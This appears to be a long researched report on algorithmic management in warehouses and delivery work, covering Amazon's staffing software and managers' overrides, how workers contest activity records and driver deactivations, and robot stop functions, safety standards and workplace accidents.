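Some managers also had a partly self-interested reason, which was to keep extra people in their own areas to protect output there. A manager gets most of the benefit of a spare worker, while the shortage harms another area, so choices that make sense for each manager can leave the whole building worse off. Software that tracks every area has an advantage here.

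However, spare workers help keep queues short. In the simplest model of a queue, packages arrive at random at a single station, and the average number of packages there is *ρ*/(1 – *ρ*), where *ρ* is the share of time the worker is busy. This gives 4 packages if the worker is busy 80% of the time and 19 if the worker is busy 95% of the time. Some of the idle time in Amazon's productivity reviews was therefore probably keeping queues short. Areas that share spare workers need fewer in total than if each area kept its own. This is a good argument for Full Facility Load Balancing, but only if workers can move before the queue builds up.

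### The planners' case for enforcement

Amazon's planners concluded from the resistance that good recommendations were necessary but not enough to change behaviour, because manual changes and old habits would weaken even the best models unless the system enforced its decisions. They also argued that nobody could meaningfully measure an algorithm's accuracy without enforcement. Their roadmap called for closer tracking of overrides and limits on how far managers could depart from the recommendations. In a planning document quoted by Shopifreaks, they wrote that "hard enforcement is the end goal for 2026."

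The planners were partly right about measurement, because when managers cancel a move, Amazon can't see how it would have turned out. But Amazon can still compare the software's volume forecasts with actual volumes, which would show whether the software wrongly predicts that brief lulls will last. Measuring the effect of the moves themselves would require making managers follow the software, but only on a random selection of shifts.

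One of Amazon's measures of success for 2026 was fewer interventions by managers in staffing. Hard enforcement reduces interventions automatically, even if more packages leave late. Late packages and total hours worked, including hidden hours, would be better evidence of whether the software was improving the operation.

Amazon had tried a softer approach seven years earlier. BloombergQuint describes AutoFlow, a staffing program that refreshed its recommendations every 15 minutes. At first, it would propose half an employee at one station and half at another. In spring 2019, executives told the managers of a warehouse called BFI4 to rely on it. Managers could override AutoFlow if they saw something go wrong, but the executives mostly wanted them to hold back. Shobe, who ran the shipping department, recalled the early message as "let the train run into the wall and let them learn from it".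 This was hard to accept because Shobe's team could do better than the software.

AutoFlow also overreacted to modest changes at first, a fault managers later reported in the newer tools. Engineers did stop it from splitting workers in half in its recommendations, which supports Amazon's view that early faults are a poor guide to how a finished system will perform. But if Amazon had already encountered overreaction in 2019, the managers of 2026 have some reason to be impatient. The BFI4 arrangement suggests that a company can let its software make mistakes and learn from them while managers keep the power to intervene. Because the executives had accepted in advance that things would go wrong, a manager who followed a bad recommendation had some protection from blame.

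### Amazon's public reply

Amazon told Business Insider that the premise of the July report was incorrect. It said that it was testing the technology at a small number of US sites and that managers still made the final staffing decisions, with better information from the software. It said that some of the quoted material came from an early planning document that recorded isolated observations, and that the problems were neither widespread nor persistent. It also said that the Slack channel included only a few managers and existed to collect constructive feedback. *Менеджеры Amazon умоляли Безоса отключить ИИ на складах компании*, from the Ukrainian news agency УНИАН, adds that Amazon said the current version differs considerably from the early ones and that the company will make adjustments before deciding whether to expand.

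The Slack messages don't show what most managers thought, because a channel for reporting problems will be full of complaints and Business Insider presumably chose the most striking ones. The planning documents are stronger evidence. They were written to promote the software, yet they reported overstaffing and hidden hours at some sites and included a roadmap centered on stopping overrides. They may also have exaggerated how often managers disobeyed, since a team that wants stricter controls has a reason to stress it.

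Amazon says that managers make the final decision, which is hard to reconcile with a test of enforcement that a manager had to ask someone else to stop. The two accounts could both be true if the test was brief and Amazon then changed the settings, or if managers could get exceptions. But if managers could depart from the recommendations only within limits, they would not have the final say over at least some moves.

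PEX Network's *Amazon debuts Blue Jay robot to boost AI-driven automation in operations* reports that Amazon describes another system, Project Eluna, as recommending actions to operators. That description may not remain accurate for long, since DOPLERS and Full Facility Load Balancing also began as advisory tools.

In June, Amazon aimed to bring load balancing to all its robotic fulfilment centres in North America within the year, though it has said its expansion plans may change. The stricter controls were still at the planning stage when Shopifreaks covered the dispute on 20 July.

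If Amazon introduces hard enforcement, it will have to decide who is responsible for a late shipment. Shopifreaks points out that it is difficult to get managers to trust software while holding them accountable for its decisions. Amazon can reasonably ask a manager why she did not override a bad move, but not if the software blocked her. It could let her record objections to blocked changes, which would help separate her mistakes from the software's. The worker who has to move has even less power. She can tell her manager that the move is a mistake, but under hard enforcement the manager may be unable to cancel it.

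## What workers say about querying and correcting the system

Amazon's managers could ask a colleague in the product team to suspend the staffing software. Workers who pick, stow and pack usually have to go through those managers, often to get their own activity records corrected. Cheon and Erickson describe this process in detail.

Cheon found her 16 interviewees in three online communities run by Amazon warehouse workers, two on Reddit and one on Discord. They came from 16 warehouses in 12 US states. Most were in their twenties and none was a manager. Many others declined because they suspected she worked for Amazon, they had signed non-disclosure agreements or they were too tired. Members of such forums may have more complaints than their colleagues and know more about the system. The interviews are therefore good evidence of how workers try to correct a record, but they don't show how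 often those attempts succeed, and they give only the workers' side of each dispute.

### How a worker corrects a gap in her record

If a conveyor jams and a packer has nothing to scan for 20 minutes, her record looks the same as if she had left her station, because the system measures activity by the time between scans. Workers said that a gap of more than about three to five minutes counts as time off task. A stoppage can also lower her productivity figures.

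Next, a manager asks her what she was doing. One worker described answering as "bridging" the dead time between two scans. If the manager believes her, he may clear the record or let the matter drop. If he doesn't, he can give her a verbal warning, then more serious discipline. One worker said that more than two hours of recorded time off task meant instant dismissal.

If a packer says a jam slowed her down, the manager can check her account against the records of the packers beside her, because a jam affects everyone on the line. Other explanations are harder to check. Scanners sometimes log people out in the middle of a task, and a worker who loses ten minutes that way may have no evidence except her own account.

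The result depends heavily on whether the manager trusts the worker. One interviewee, whose record wrongly showed an hour's break, felt lucky to be on good terms with the managers and thought others might have had trouble. Another said managers sometimes blamed him for gaps that were not his fault. The workers did not describe any independent check on the manager's decision, so two people with the same gap and explanation could end up with different records.

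Managers who can clear a wrongly recorded gap can also misstate what a worker did, and they may have their own reasons for doing so. One worker said managers often hid hours that would otherwise lower their area's output per hour, the practice Amazon complained about in its leaked planning documents.

According to Truthout, court documents show that Amazon cited a worker in New Jersey for being off task for six minutes during a night shift. At another warehouse, with about 5,300 workers, the company issued about 13,000 disciplinary notices in a year. That is about 2.5 per job, though fewer per person if many workers were replaced during the year. The figures don't show how many notices workers contested or managers withdrew.

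### Work that produces no scans

One interviewee who trained new colleagues had to enter a labour code to explain why so little work was being recorded in the system. In some warehouses, managers make these entries for everyone. A worker there who clears empty totes depends on her manager to enter that work, and if he forgets, she has to account for it afterwards.

A worker may not know that managers enter some jobs into the system manually. One woman assumed that the computer tracked all her work, because managers scanned her badge and told her it was to stop the computer marking her as off task. When they moved her to carrying totes, she noticed that nobody scanned her badge any more, asked why, and learned that managers entered that job manually. Another worker learned that the system counted his packages when managers told him his rate in his first week. He preferred searching online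 to asking a manager how they knew.

These forums partly replace an explanation from the employer, but the answers come from people in other buildings, where practice may differ. The problem extends beyond Cheon's interviewees. An investigation by the US Senate's HELP Committee, which deals with labour, found that Amazon rarely tells warehouse workers exactly what their productivity goals are. A worker who doesn't know her target cannot easily tell whether the system has measured her against the wrong one.

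Some workers complain about the rules rather than errors in applying them. One interviewee said that the rate included a 15-minute break, so people had to work faster afterwards to make up for it. The same person thought the rate gave too little credit for large or awkward items. A manager can excuse a low figure in such cases, but the next worker will have the same problem.

When explaining themselves doesn't help, some workers find informal ways to raise their recorded rate or to rest without logging time off task. They mostly do this alone, although they share ideas online. Cheon and Erickson point out that many of these workarounds also serve the employer's aims, since the worker is still trying to meet the target. But the workarounds make the records less accurate, and a target may look more achievable than it is if workers meet it only in the records.

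*Implications of algorithmic management for work, employment and social dialogue* (Riso, Adăscăliței and Oosterwijk, 2025), a literature review for the EU agency Eurofound, argues that workers in conventional workplaces have little room for covert tactics because they are supervised more directly than workers on delivery or taxi apps. Amazon's warehouse workers seem to have more room than that, though Amazon dismissed friends of one interviewee after catching them taking unauthorised breaks.

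### Managers who can edit a record but not explain it

Craig Gent, who studied food distribution work, reached a different conclusion about managers. In Cheon and Erickson's summary of his work, algorithmic management kept managers away from the warehouse floor and weakened their authority, and the systems' logic was as unfamiliar to them as to the workers. In Computer Weekly's *AI disempowers logistics workers while intensifying their work*, Gent says that managers are "no more wise to the inner workings of these systems than workers are". The managers in Cheon and Erickson's own account are much more active, walking the floor, scanning badges, demanding explanations and changing records.

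Both accounts can be true, because correcting a record and explaining a system take different knowledge. A manager has to know what the packer was doing in order to clear a gap in her record, and how the software or head office set her target in order to explain why it is 300 units an hour. A worker may therefore succeed in contesting a warning for time lost to a jammed conveyor but get no useful answer when she queries the target.

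Zanoni and colleagues found some support in Europe for Gent's view. A Belgian warehouse manager called the warehouse management system "a black box". An outside company develops and maintains it, and he could ask for a change but did not know whether it was possible.

Managers may also lack the time to investigate. Bloomberg Businessweek reported that an average US logistics supervisor oversaw about 10 workers in 2012 and almost twice as many in 2020. A former Amazon shift supervisor in Oregon had hundreds of people reporting to him and said he was too rushed to get to know them. A manager with that many workers can't look closely at many 20-minute gaps. Amazon says such experiences are not typical and that most of its warehouse processes allow human oversight or intervention.

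At one British retailer in the study by Zanoni and colleagues, managers had lost most of their discretion. A union representative said that if he underperformed for two weeks, the system would email his manager, who had to forward the message, and dismissal could follow. Managers had previously been able to consider personal circumstances. This was the only such case among the nine companies, and the description comes from the union. An automatic rule prevents managers from favouring their friends, but it also prevents them from excusing someone whose conveyor broke down, unless the system can record the breakdown first.

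### Workers' say over new technology

Workers could avoid some of these disputes if they had a say before a company introduced a system. Zanoni and colleagues carried out 152 interviews inside the nine companies, including 81 with warehouse workers. They did another 85 with unions, employers' associations, technology suppliers and other outside organisations. They chose companies that varied in technology, type of warehouse and use of temporary staff. The study is therefore broader than one about Amazon alone, but nine companies are too few to establish how common a practice is across Europe. The researchers also needed the companies to let them in, which the harshest employers may be less willing to do.

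Many interviewees said the technology had left them little room to use their own judgement. A British worker said that management wanted people who follow instructions "like robots". A Belgian worker at a station where machines deliver the goods said that after a while you stop thinking. But some workers, especially students and others who did not plan to stay, liked clear, predictable tasks with little responsibility.

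Workers had little influence over the choice of technology. Management and technology departments generally chose it with the supplier, often without even the personnel department. In Britain and Poland, only two of the six companies involved workers in the choice. At one of these, a supermarket chain in South Yorkshire, the union had negotiated an agreement that new technology should benefit the workforce. Workers there went with an operations manager to see a robotic picking arm. They told him it worked but was not what they needed, and the company did not buy it.

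In Belgium, where works councils and unions are stronger, a car-parts warehouse dropped a plan to replace voice instructions with handheld scanners. A union representative said that workers had stopped the scanners because they strained the neck. A manager at a car-parts warehouse in the same study preferred voice instructions because, in a test of scanners, quality and productivity had fallen and drivers were looking at the device instead of the road ahead. If both were describing the same trial, the company had its own reasons to drop the scanners, and it is unclear whether the workers' complaint would have been enough without the fall in productivity.

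The Belgian case also shows the value of a trial in which workers can reject the result. A British worker said management gave new scanners to selected people and asked for feedback without involving the union. A Polish worker complained that a waste-handling robot kept breaking down and people had to keep going over to fix it.

Temporary workers had the least say. Agencies can stop offering shifts to someone who complains, and a British union representative said he had to be careful about pushing too hard on temporary workers' behalf because they could lose their work. In one British warehouse, only temporary workers had productivity targets, so they had the most reason to contest their rate even though they were the easiest to get rid of.

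### Amazon's official channels

For *Fairwork Amazon Report 2024*, Ustek Spilda, Brittain and colleagues (2024) interviewed 22 workers from several kinds of Amazon site in Britain, visited two sites in Manchester and talked to managers. They concluded that workers were losing the ability to understand and intervene in the decisions that govern their daily work. One interviewee knew that missing her rate could lead to coaching or discipline, but did not really know how Amazon calculated it. Amazon says its workers have several ways to raise a problem.

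Amazon replied that it listens to suggestions and often acts on them. Its open-door policy lets employees raise questions and concerns directly or anonymously, and it also holds meetings called Associate Forums. These channels may work well for reporting a broken fan or a badly placed shelf. But an anonymous comment is little help in correcting a worker's personal record, because the person correcting it has to know whose record it is.

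The researchers also talked to strikers on picket lines and to union organisers, so they probably heard from more dissatisfied workers than a random sample would have included. Twenty-two interviews are too few to estimate how many workers have had a problem solved through the open-door policy, and Amazon gave no figures in its reply.

Amazon also asks employees a daily survey question through its Connections program, and it has cited the results in response to criticism. Many employees told Fortune (2024) that their colleagues do not answer honestly. If workers fear that a critical answer will cause trouble, the survey will understate the problems they are least able to raise in person.

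### What surveys can and cannot show

Surveys can show how many people might need to correct a system. The OECD's *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces?* reports a survey of more than 6,000 mid-level managers in six countries. In the United States, 90% said their firm used at least one tool to instruct, monitor or evaluate workers. The share averaged 79% across France, Germany, Italy and Spain, and was 40% in Japan.

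These figures are high partly because the definition covers 15 uses, from allocating shifts to punishing poor performance, and includes simple software that only collects data. Desmarais (2025) reports a much lower figure from a study for the European Commission, which found that a quarter of European workplaces used algorithms or AI to automate decisions that managers had traditionally made. Software for sanctioning poor performance is rarer still. In the OECD survey, 14% of managers said their firm had it, compared with 23% for software that rewards good performance.

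Among managers who used such tools, 28% said it was unclear who was accountable for a wrong decision, and 27% said they could not follow the software's logic. This supports Gent's observation, although most did not report trouble following the logic. Nearly two-thirds had at least one concern about the tools, but 60% thought they had improved their decisions, partly by giving them more information and autonomy. However, a manager's autonomy is not the same as a worker's, and the survey covers the whole economy rather than warehouses specifically.

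Nearly 90% of managers said that their firm had at least one safeguard, such as guidelines, audits, a complaints channel or consultation with workers. Almost two-thirds of firms consulted workers, compared with the two in six that Zanoni and colleagues found in Britain and Poland. The samples differ, and managers and workers may also define consultation differently. A manager could count a meeting that announces a new scanner as consultation, while the workers who attended might say that nobody had asked them anything.

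Many workers don't know whether their employer uses algorithmic management tools. Holubová (2022), in *Algorithmic Management*, surveyed 1,395 European workers for a trade union project. A third said their employer used these tools, a third believed it did not, and the rest did not know. Awareness could be even lower among other workers, because a union survey may attract people interested in the subject.

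Two surveys of warehouse workers come from the United States. Khan's *At Work and Under Watch*, a report for the charity Oxfam, uses responses from 1,484 Amazon and 444 Walmart warehouse workers and compares some of those responses with an earlier survey of the warehouse industry.

| Share of workers who said that | Amazon | Walmart | Warehouse industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology measures their speed in detail always or most of the time | 72% | 67% | 58% |
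| Technology can tell whether they are actively working always or most of the time | 77% | 62% | 47% |

About 70% of workers at both companies could not confirm that their employer adequately explains how it uses their data. This group may include both people who were unsure and people who had looked for an explanation and found none. The question was about data in general, so the result does not show how many workers had tried to query a particular decision.

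The researchers reached workers through social media and adjusted the results to match the companies' workforces by race and gender. The Amazon survey covered 451 facilities in 42 states, according to *Pain Points* (2023), the original report from the University of Illinois Chicago's Center for Urban Economic Development. A random sample with the same number of respondents would have a margin of error of about 2.5 percentage points. But people who complete an online survey with 98 questions (Fortune, 2023) may differ from their colleagues in ways that adjusting for race and gender cannot correct, because angry workers have more reason to finish it than contented ones.

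UNI Global Union's *Amazon workers in 8 countries say intrusive monitoring is making them sick* describes a survey in which several workers with conditions such as irritable bowel syndrome, who need more time in the toilet, reported conflicts over time off task and said Amazon did not accommodate them. According to TIME, a communications agency ran the survey for the union and received more than 2,000 responses. The survey can't establish how common these conflicts are. The accounts do show a weakness in correcting gaps in recorded activity one at a time, because a worker with a chronic illness may have to explain the same private matter repeatedly, sometimes to a manager she has never met.

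Union contracts may help workers query these systems. Equitable Growth's *How union contracts are protecting U.S. workers from automated management and surveillance* (2026) uses a 2025 survey of American union members. Members reported how many of six types of provision on automated management and surveillance their contract contained, and rated from 1 to 5 how well they understood the tools and how much meaningful input they had into the use of technology. After adjustment for the worker's background, industry and union, each additional provision was associated with scores 0.15 points higher for understanding and 0.21 points higher for input. The difference between having none and having all six would therefore be about 0.9 points for understanding and 1.3 points for input.

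The difference is substantial, but the provisions may not have caused all of it. Members who follow union business closely probably know more about both the software and the contract, and so report more provisions. A union strong enough to win such clauses may also be good at getting answers without them.

### Delivery drivers and the routes they cannot correct

Drivers often have no manager nearby who can see the problem. Marc Francis, who delivered for the British company Parcelforce as an independent contractor, told Computer Weekly that the company's route planner sometimes failed to find an address or gave him a route that made him miss the delivery time. The failed deliveries came out of his pay. Francis is a leading plaintiff in a case against Parcelforce over drivers' employment status. The company gave no comment on the record.

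Adrienne Williams, a former Amazon driver in the United States who now researches AI, said that she and her colleagues could not get clear errors in routes and navigation corrected. Unsafe routes sometimes stayed in use despite many complaints, because drivers could not reach anyone senior enough to change them. Amazon replied that driver feedback is central to improving its routes, and that its planning accounts for walking distance, package weight and weather. Both accounts could be true if Amazon uses drivers' comments to improve routes in general but seldom fixes a particular route quickly.

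### Drivers who lose their jobs through an app

Independent contractors use the Amazon Flex app to book blocks of delivery work, and Amazon can end the arrangement by deactivating a driver's account. Bajgiran, a Harvard law student writing for the labour blog OnLabor, collected complaints from drivers' forums and press reports. Drivers blamed deactivations on locked gates, rain, traffic and wrong directions. Others blamed the selfies that Amazon has required since 2019 to stop people sharing accounts. Some said the face check failed because they had shaved off a beard, lost weight or taken the picture in poor light.

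The app shows a driver only a rating of Fantastic, Great, Fair or At Risk, not exactly how Amazon calculates it. Some drivers said that a single late delivery, even an unavoidable one, could take months to recover from. One driver complained that when Amazon closed his account, it did not tell him in the email which standard he had failed to meet. Without that information, a driver cannot tell whether to send a new photograph, proof of a locked gate or an apology.

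Amazon's *Deactivation Policy* (2025), in force since 1 January 2025, lists more grounds for deactivation. Drivers must arrive on time, deliver on time and complete deliveries to the satisfaction of both Amazon and the customer. They must also tell Amazon immediately about anything that prevents them from delivering safely and reasonably. The policy does not specify whether such a report excuses a late parcel, and it describes no way to appeal. It clearly permits one kind of deviation, which is not following customer instructions that are unreasonable or conflict with health and safety law.

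According to Bajgiran, a driver has ten days to appeal and cannot work through the app in the meantime. If she loses, she can go to arbitration, typically for a $200 filing fee. For a driver who would expect to earn another $2,000 from Flex and has a one in twenty chance of winning, the claim is worth $100 on average, half the fee. A driver with a good case may therefore still sensibly give up.

Bajgiran says that drivers appeal to a bot and usually lose. The Batch, an AI newsletter, relays Bloomberg's more cautious account, in which drivers and anonymous sources said the replies seemed automated and appeals rarely succeeded. A former Amazon manager told Bloomberg that the company knew the system's flaws could bring bad publicity but had decided the gain in efficiency was worth the risk.

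Amazon disputes that software dismisses people. A spokesperson told The Batch that human managers review drivers the system flags for poor performance, and that an algorithm does not make the final decision.

A busy reviewer might well read an appeal and send a standard email, so the email does not prove that nobody read it. But a person's approval is not human review if she never saw the driver's explanation. Reviewers might examine a flagged driver before deactivation and then leave most replies to software, which would fit both accounts.

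The drivers' complaints don't show how often appeals succeed. Forums attract people who lost their accounts, and a driver who got hers back within a day has less reason to post. Amazon could publish how many appeals it receives, how many it grants and for what reasons, with separate figures for failed selfies. A person should be able to correct a mistaken identity check easily by comparing two photographs, so a low success rate for those appeals would be hard to defend. A low rate for late deliveries would be harder to interpret, because some of those drivers were late through their own fault.

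## Safety: stopping machines, refusing dangerous work and who is held responsible

People need to be able to act on a dangerous decision before it does harm, because an injury, unlike the loss of a driver's account, can't be reversed on appeal. Depending on the danger, they may have to stop a machine, refuse an instruction or slow down, and a worker can have one of these powers without the others. For example, a packer may have a button that stops her conveyor, but risk losing her job if she refuses to work under a leaking roof, and get a warning if she slows down because her shoulder hurts.

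### Emergency stops, protective stops and restarts

A person triggers an *emergency stop* by hand, usually with a red button. A safety device triggers a *protective stop*, for example when a laser scanner on a mobile robot detects somebody's leg. A protective stop does not depend on anyone noticing the danger, which matters because, as Bainbridge argued, people cannot watch a reliable machine closely for long. The emergency stop is for dangers the sensors miss, such as a load about to topple.

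The two kinds of stop also end differently. The *Mobile Robot HD Safety Manual*, for a transport robot made by Omron, describes a protective stop in which the robot brakes as hard as it can and cuts power to its motors. Without human approval, it then waits at least two seconds, checks that it has room to move and plans a way around the obstacle. It may turn and set off in a new direction. After an emergency stop, someone has to resolve the problem and restart the robot by hand.

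Automatic restarts are convenient where people cross the robots' paths all day, but they are safe only if the sensors can detect everyone who might get hurt. *Industrial Robot Systems and Industrial Robot System Safety*, a manual for inspectors at the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), accepts them for robots that share a space with people only if the system can ensure nobody is still in that space.

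A person who restarts a machine needs to be able to check the same thing. Omron's *Let's Get Practical*, a guide to one safety standard, explains that start and reset controls should be placed where the person using them can clearly see the danger area. Designers also commonly separate the reset from the start, so that pressing reset does not move the machine but only readies it to accept a start command.

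An employer has little reason to restrict who may stop a machine, because a needless stop usually delays work by only a few minutes, while failing to stop the machine can kill someone. Restarting it too soon can also kill someone, so it makes sense to allow a restart only by a person who has checked the danger area, even if work is delayed.

Practice can be looser than this. In Truthdig's *Warehouse Diaries*, a journalist describes working as a "jam breaker" at an automated Amazon sorting centre near Pittsburgh, after two half-shifts of watching corporate videos. When his belt stopped, he did not know what to do, and packages backed up until the people unloading trucks had to stop too. Eventually an assistant arrived and told him to press RESET and then START. Nobody was hurt, and the assistant may have checked the belt on his way. But a worker who has learned only which buttons to press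 does not know what to check first.

### What the standards require

The main international standard for driverless warehouse vehicles is ISO 3691-4, whose current edition is ISO (2023). It covers vehicles from automated forklifts to small mobile robots, and has requirements for emergency stops, detecting people in a vehicle's path and avoiding automatic restarts. It applies to normal use and to misuse the manufacturer could reasonably foresee.

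ISO 10218 covers industrial robot arms, such as those that lift packages off a belt. The revised standard (ISO, 2025) has separate requirements for emergency, protective and normal stops. According to *The new standards for industrial robots*, an IBF Solutions article by a member of the ISO robotics committee, robot installations must have both an emergency stop and a protective stop, and the protective stop must by default be the more reliable of the two.

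| Function | What it must do | Default reliability level |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency stop | End all hazardous machine functions | PL c |
| Protective stop | End the hazardous functions that the safety device controls | PL d |
| Reduced speed | Keep the robot at or below 250 mm per second | PL d |

PL stands for "performance level". In the standard that defines these levels, PL c means fewer than three dangerous failures per million hours of operation, and PL d means fewer than one. The stricter level for protective stops makes sense if they are the main protection and the button is a backup. Designers may choose a different level after a fuller risk assessment.

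The normal stop is for ordinary purposes, such as the end of a shift, and should not make the robot drop its load. It is also meant to discourage people from using the emergency stop for routine pauses. If workers often press the emergency stop just to straighten a box, their colleagues may stop treating it as a sign of danger.

Since 7 September 2026, a robot that meets the revised standard is legally presumed to meet the corresponding EU safety requirements. But ISO 3691-4 does not apply to vehicles made before its publication in June 2023, so a warehouse may have old and new robots built to different rules. The second part of ISO 10218 also excludes the driving part of a robot arm mounted on a mobile base (ISO, 2025). The builder of such a machine has to combine standards and check, for instance, that a sudden stop by the base does not throw the load out of the gripper.

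### Accidents during jams, repairs and restarts

In December 2015, a dock coordinator at a water-bottling plant in Washington State died under the forks of a driverless forklift. According to the preliminary account in the state Department of Labor & Industries' *Warehouse Worker Crushed by Forks of Laser Guided Vehicle*, when the forklift's sensors detected an obstacle, it stopped and sounded an alarm until somebody removed the obstacle. The manufacturer instructed workers in its manual to trigger an emergency stop before doing so. If they did not, the forklift resumed work as soon as the obstacle was gone.

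Investigators believe that the coordinator reached under the raised forks, without pressing the emergency stop, to pull out a strip of plastic wrap. He was probably outside the area that the sensors covered. Once the plastic was out, the system reset and the forks came down on him. The protective stop had worked as designed, but clearing the obstacle also served as the command to restart. A colleague pressed the emergency stop when he saw the forklift moving again, but it was too late.

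OSHA describes a similar accident in which a light-beam sensor had stopped a robot. A service worker cleaned the sensor's reflector while the robot was in automatic mode. The sensor then signalled that the way was clear, and the robot resumed its programmed path and hit him.

The usual protection during repairs is *lockout*, which means cutting off a machine's power and padlocking the switch. If several people are working on the machine, each adds a lock, so nobody can restart it until the last person has finished. But lockout works only if it covers every part that could move. NIOSH's *Machine Operator Crushed by Robotic Platform*, an investigation of a 1999 death at a Nebraska meat-packing plant, shows how people can miss one. A technician had shut off the conveyor he was repairing, but not the robotic platform that collected boxes from the conveyor below it. A 23-year-old operator who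 was watching stepped on the lower conveyor and broke a light beam. This signalled that a box was ready, and the platform, which weighed about 300 pounds, came down on his head.

The company had posted the correct procedure, trained the operator in lockout and previously dismissed people who broke the rule. The layout probably contributed, because the conveyor's switch was beside the technician while the platform's was on the floor below. The company later installed a protective grate, which helps even when somebody forgets the procedure.

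Lockout problems persist. In November 2025, Nicholas Acker, who worked on mail-processing equipment, died in a sorting machine at a US Postal Service distribution centre in Allen Park, Michigan. ClickOnDetroit's *OSHA fines USPS amid investigation into death of Allen Park postal worker* (2026) reports that he had apparently been dead for hours when firefighters arrived. OSHA cited the Postal Service for failing to inspect its lockout procedures for one set of conveyors at least once a year, which exposed employees searching for mail to the risk of getting caught in the equipment.

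The other citations concern repairs to a different conveyor in January 2026, more than two months after the death. Maintenance staff were not adding their own locks, and there was no proper handover of locks between shifts. The settlement was $26,481. The citations are good evidence of weak lockout practice at the site, but they do not show how Acker came to be in the machine or whether anyone could have stopped it in time.

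Some workers are killed on the way to a jam. In May 2023, Caes Gruesbeck, aged 20, was driving a raised lift towards a blocked overhead conveyor at an Amazon warehouse in Fort Wayne, Indiana, when his head hit the conveyor and became trapped. WISH-TV's *Indiana fines Amazon $7,000 following death of 20-year-old employee* reports that there was too little headroom between the lift and the conveyor. Stopping the conveyor might not have saved him, because the lift was carrying him into it. The state required Amazon to mark the danger zones and train workers to avoid them. A former colleague, quoted in Inside INdiana Business' *Amazon worker details safety concerns at Fort Wayne facility*, said Gruesbeck should never have been under that conveyor.

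These accidents resemble those in earlier studies from Sweden and Japan, cited by OSHA, in which many robot accidents happened during installation, programming, testing or maintenance rather than normal operation. At such times people are closest to the machine, and some of its safeguards may be off. But investigations of deaths leave out cases where someone pressed a stop button and avoided injury, so they cannot show how often stop buttons work.

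### Why workers bypass safeguards

Workers at the bottling plant said loose strips of plastic often set off the forklifts' alarms. If this happened 20 times a shift, and an emergency stop and manual restart added 90 seconds each time, following the manual would take an extra 30 minutes a shift. Someone who skips these steps saves that time every day and almost never gets hurt, so she comes to believe from experience that the precaution is unnecessary.

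False alarms therefore make real ones less effective. The investigators recommended putting the manufacturer's rules into the company's written procedures, training workers and making spot checks. These measures would not reduce the number of alarms, but wrapping the pallets so that they shed less plastic would, as would clearing the strips before the forklift picks up the load.

Time pressure has a similar effect. OSHA lists it as a separate source of danger because people rushing to restart a line may skip a step or not notice where a colleague is standing. OSHA also names overfamiliarity as the most common problem when people work close to robots. Time pressure can come from employers or from the workers themselves. If a stoppage counts against a packer's rate, she has a reason to clear the jam herself rather than wait for a technician. To encourage workers to use the safeguards, an employer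 could exclude the time spent using them from the rate, and find out why a safety device trips so often before disciplining anyone for bypassing it.

### Refusing to deliver in dangerous weather

A delivery driver has no button that stops a route, so if a storm makes the route dangerous, she has to persuade somebody to call it off or refuse to continue.

On 10 December 2021, a tornado hit an Amazon delivery station in Edwardsville, Illinois, and killed six people. Bloomberg later published messages that a driver for an Amazon contractor exchanged with a dispatcher that evening. The driver reported tornado warnings and wanted to return. The dispatcher said to keep delivering, and later warned that bringing the packages back would count as refusing the route and that the driver would lose the job. Amazon said the dispatcher should have told the driver to take shelter and should never have threatened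 the driver's employment.

The dispatcher also argued that staying put was safer than driving back. This may have been true, since a tornado can hit the depot as easily as the van. A driver in that position needs permission to stop work and shelter wherever she is, which is different from permission to go home.

OSHA did not fine Amazon over Edwardsville. It concluded that the company had met the minimum requirements for sheltering from storms, but wrote to Amazon about weaknesses in its emergency plan. Some workers could not recall where the shelter was, and a megaphone for warning people was locked away.

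*What Trump Delivered for Amazon* (Eidelson, 2026) describes a dispute between Amazon and Johnathon Ervin, whose company in Palmdale, California, Battle-Tested Strategies, delivered only for Amazon. During a severe winter storm in 2023, the authorities closed major roads and Ervin thought his drivers should stay at home. He says the manager of the local Amazon warehouse ordered him to send them out. Ervin sent the manager videos of snowy roads blocked by cones and a police car. The manager replied that "Central Ops" required an attempt at delivery, and would not put Ervin in touch with anyone there.

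Ervin queried the decision, offered evidence and tried to escalate, but could not reach the people who apparently made it. He says he gave in because refusing would have put his only contract at risk. He later brought a lawsuit, and Amazon denies its allegations. The company told Bloomberg that it uses its own tool to flag severe weather and plans adjustments with its contractors, and that owners like Ervin have full control over their operations.

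Ervin describes a similar exchange on a day in 2022 when the temperature reached 107°F (42°C). He says he pointed out that Amazon had not followed its own policy of easing workloads in extreme heat. An Amazon representative replied it was too late to change the day's assignments, and threatened him with breach of contract when he said some packages would have to wait. Amazon disputes his account of pushing for protection from the heat and says he failed to maintain the air conditioning in his vans.

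A single address on a route can also be dangerous. Michael Leib, one of Ervin's drivers, testified that dogs had bitten him at one house and that Amazon promised to take it off his route but never did. Another driver said Amazon marked him down for being slow on a day when a customer had threatened him with a shotgun. Amazon says it does not expect drivers to deliver where they feel unsafe, and its app lets them flag dogs. But being allowed to skip a stop helps a driver less if the delay still lowers her score.

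US federal rules give employees a limited right to refuse dangerous work. They must honestly and reasonably believe that the task carries a real danger of death or serious injury, and there must be no time for an inspector to deal with it. They must also have asked the employer to fix the problem, if possible. A driver facing a tornado would probably qualify. Ervin was a business owner rather than an employee, so he probably could not have relied on this right.

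Using such a right can also be risky. SHRM's *OSHA Finds Amazon Failed to Record, Report Worker Injuries* mentions an investigation into whether Amazon retaliated against workers who raised safety concerns after a fire at its unionised warehouse in New York. The investigation followed 21 complaints, which do not prove that Amazon retaliated. But a worker deciding whether to refuse dangerous work has to consider what might happen to her before any investigation ends.

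Software can make a danger worse if it has no information about it. For *The Algorithmic-Human Manager*, a study of Indian gig work, Kumar and Narayanan (2026) interviewed 16 workers and 21 other people with knowledge of the industry. One interviewee said that an unnamed company's system kept enforcing performance targets while the warehouse was flooded. This single account does not establish how deep the water was or whether a manager excused the delays. The fault is plausible, though, because a system that measures only completed tasks cannot distinguish a worker slowed by floodwater from one who is slow for other reasons.

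Kumar and Narayanan also mention a feature that automatically logs tired drivers off. It works like a protective stop, since the driver does not have to ask for a rest and risk a refusal. A delivery company could similarly suspend routes when the authorities close roads because of the weather, and require a named manager to approve any exception.

### A pace that injures

Many warehouse injuries develop over weeks of lifting, reaching and twisting, so workers can't prevent them by pressing a stop button. They can reduce the strain only by working more slowly or taking more breaks, and both may lower their work rate.

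A December 2024 report by the Senate HELP Committee's majority staff, under chairman Bernie Sanders, describes two internal Amazon studies of this problem. The first, Project Soteria, began in 2020 and examined policies Amazon had adopted during the pandemic. Amazon had temporarily stopped disciplining workers for missing speed targets and had given them more time off. The team linked both changes to fewer injuries and recommended keeping them, but Amazon's leaders declined.

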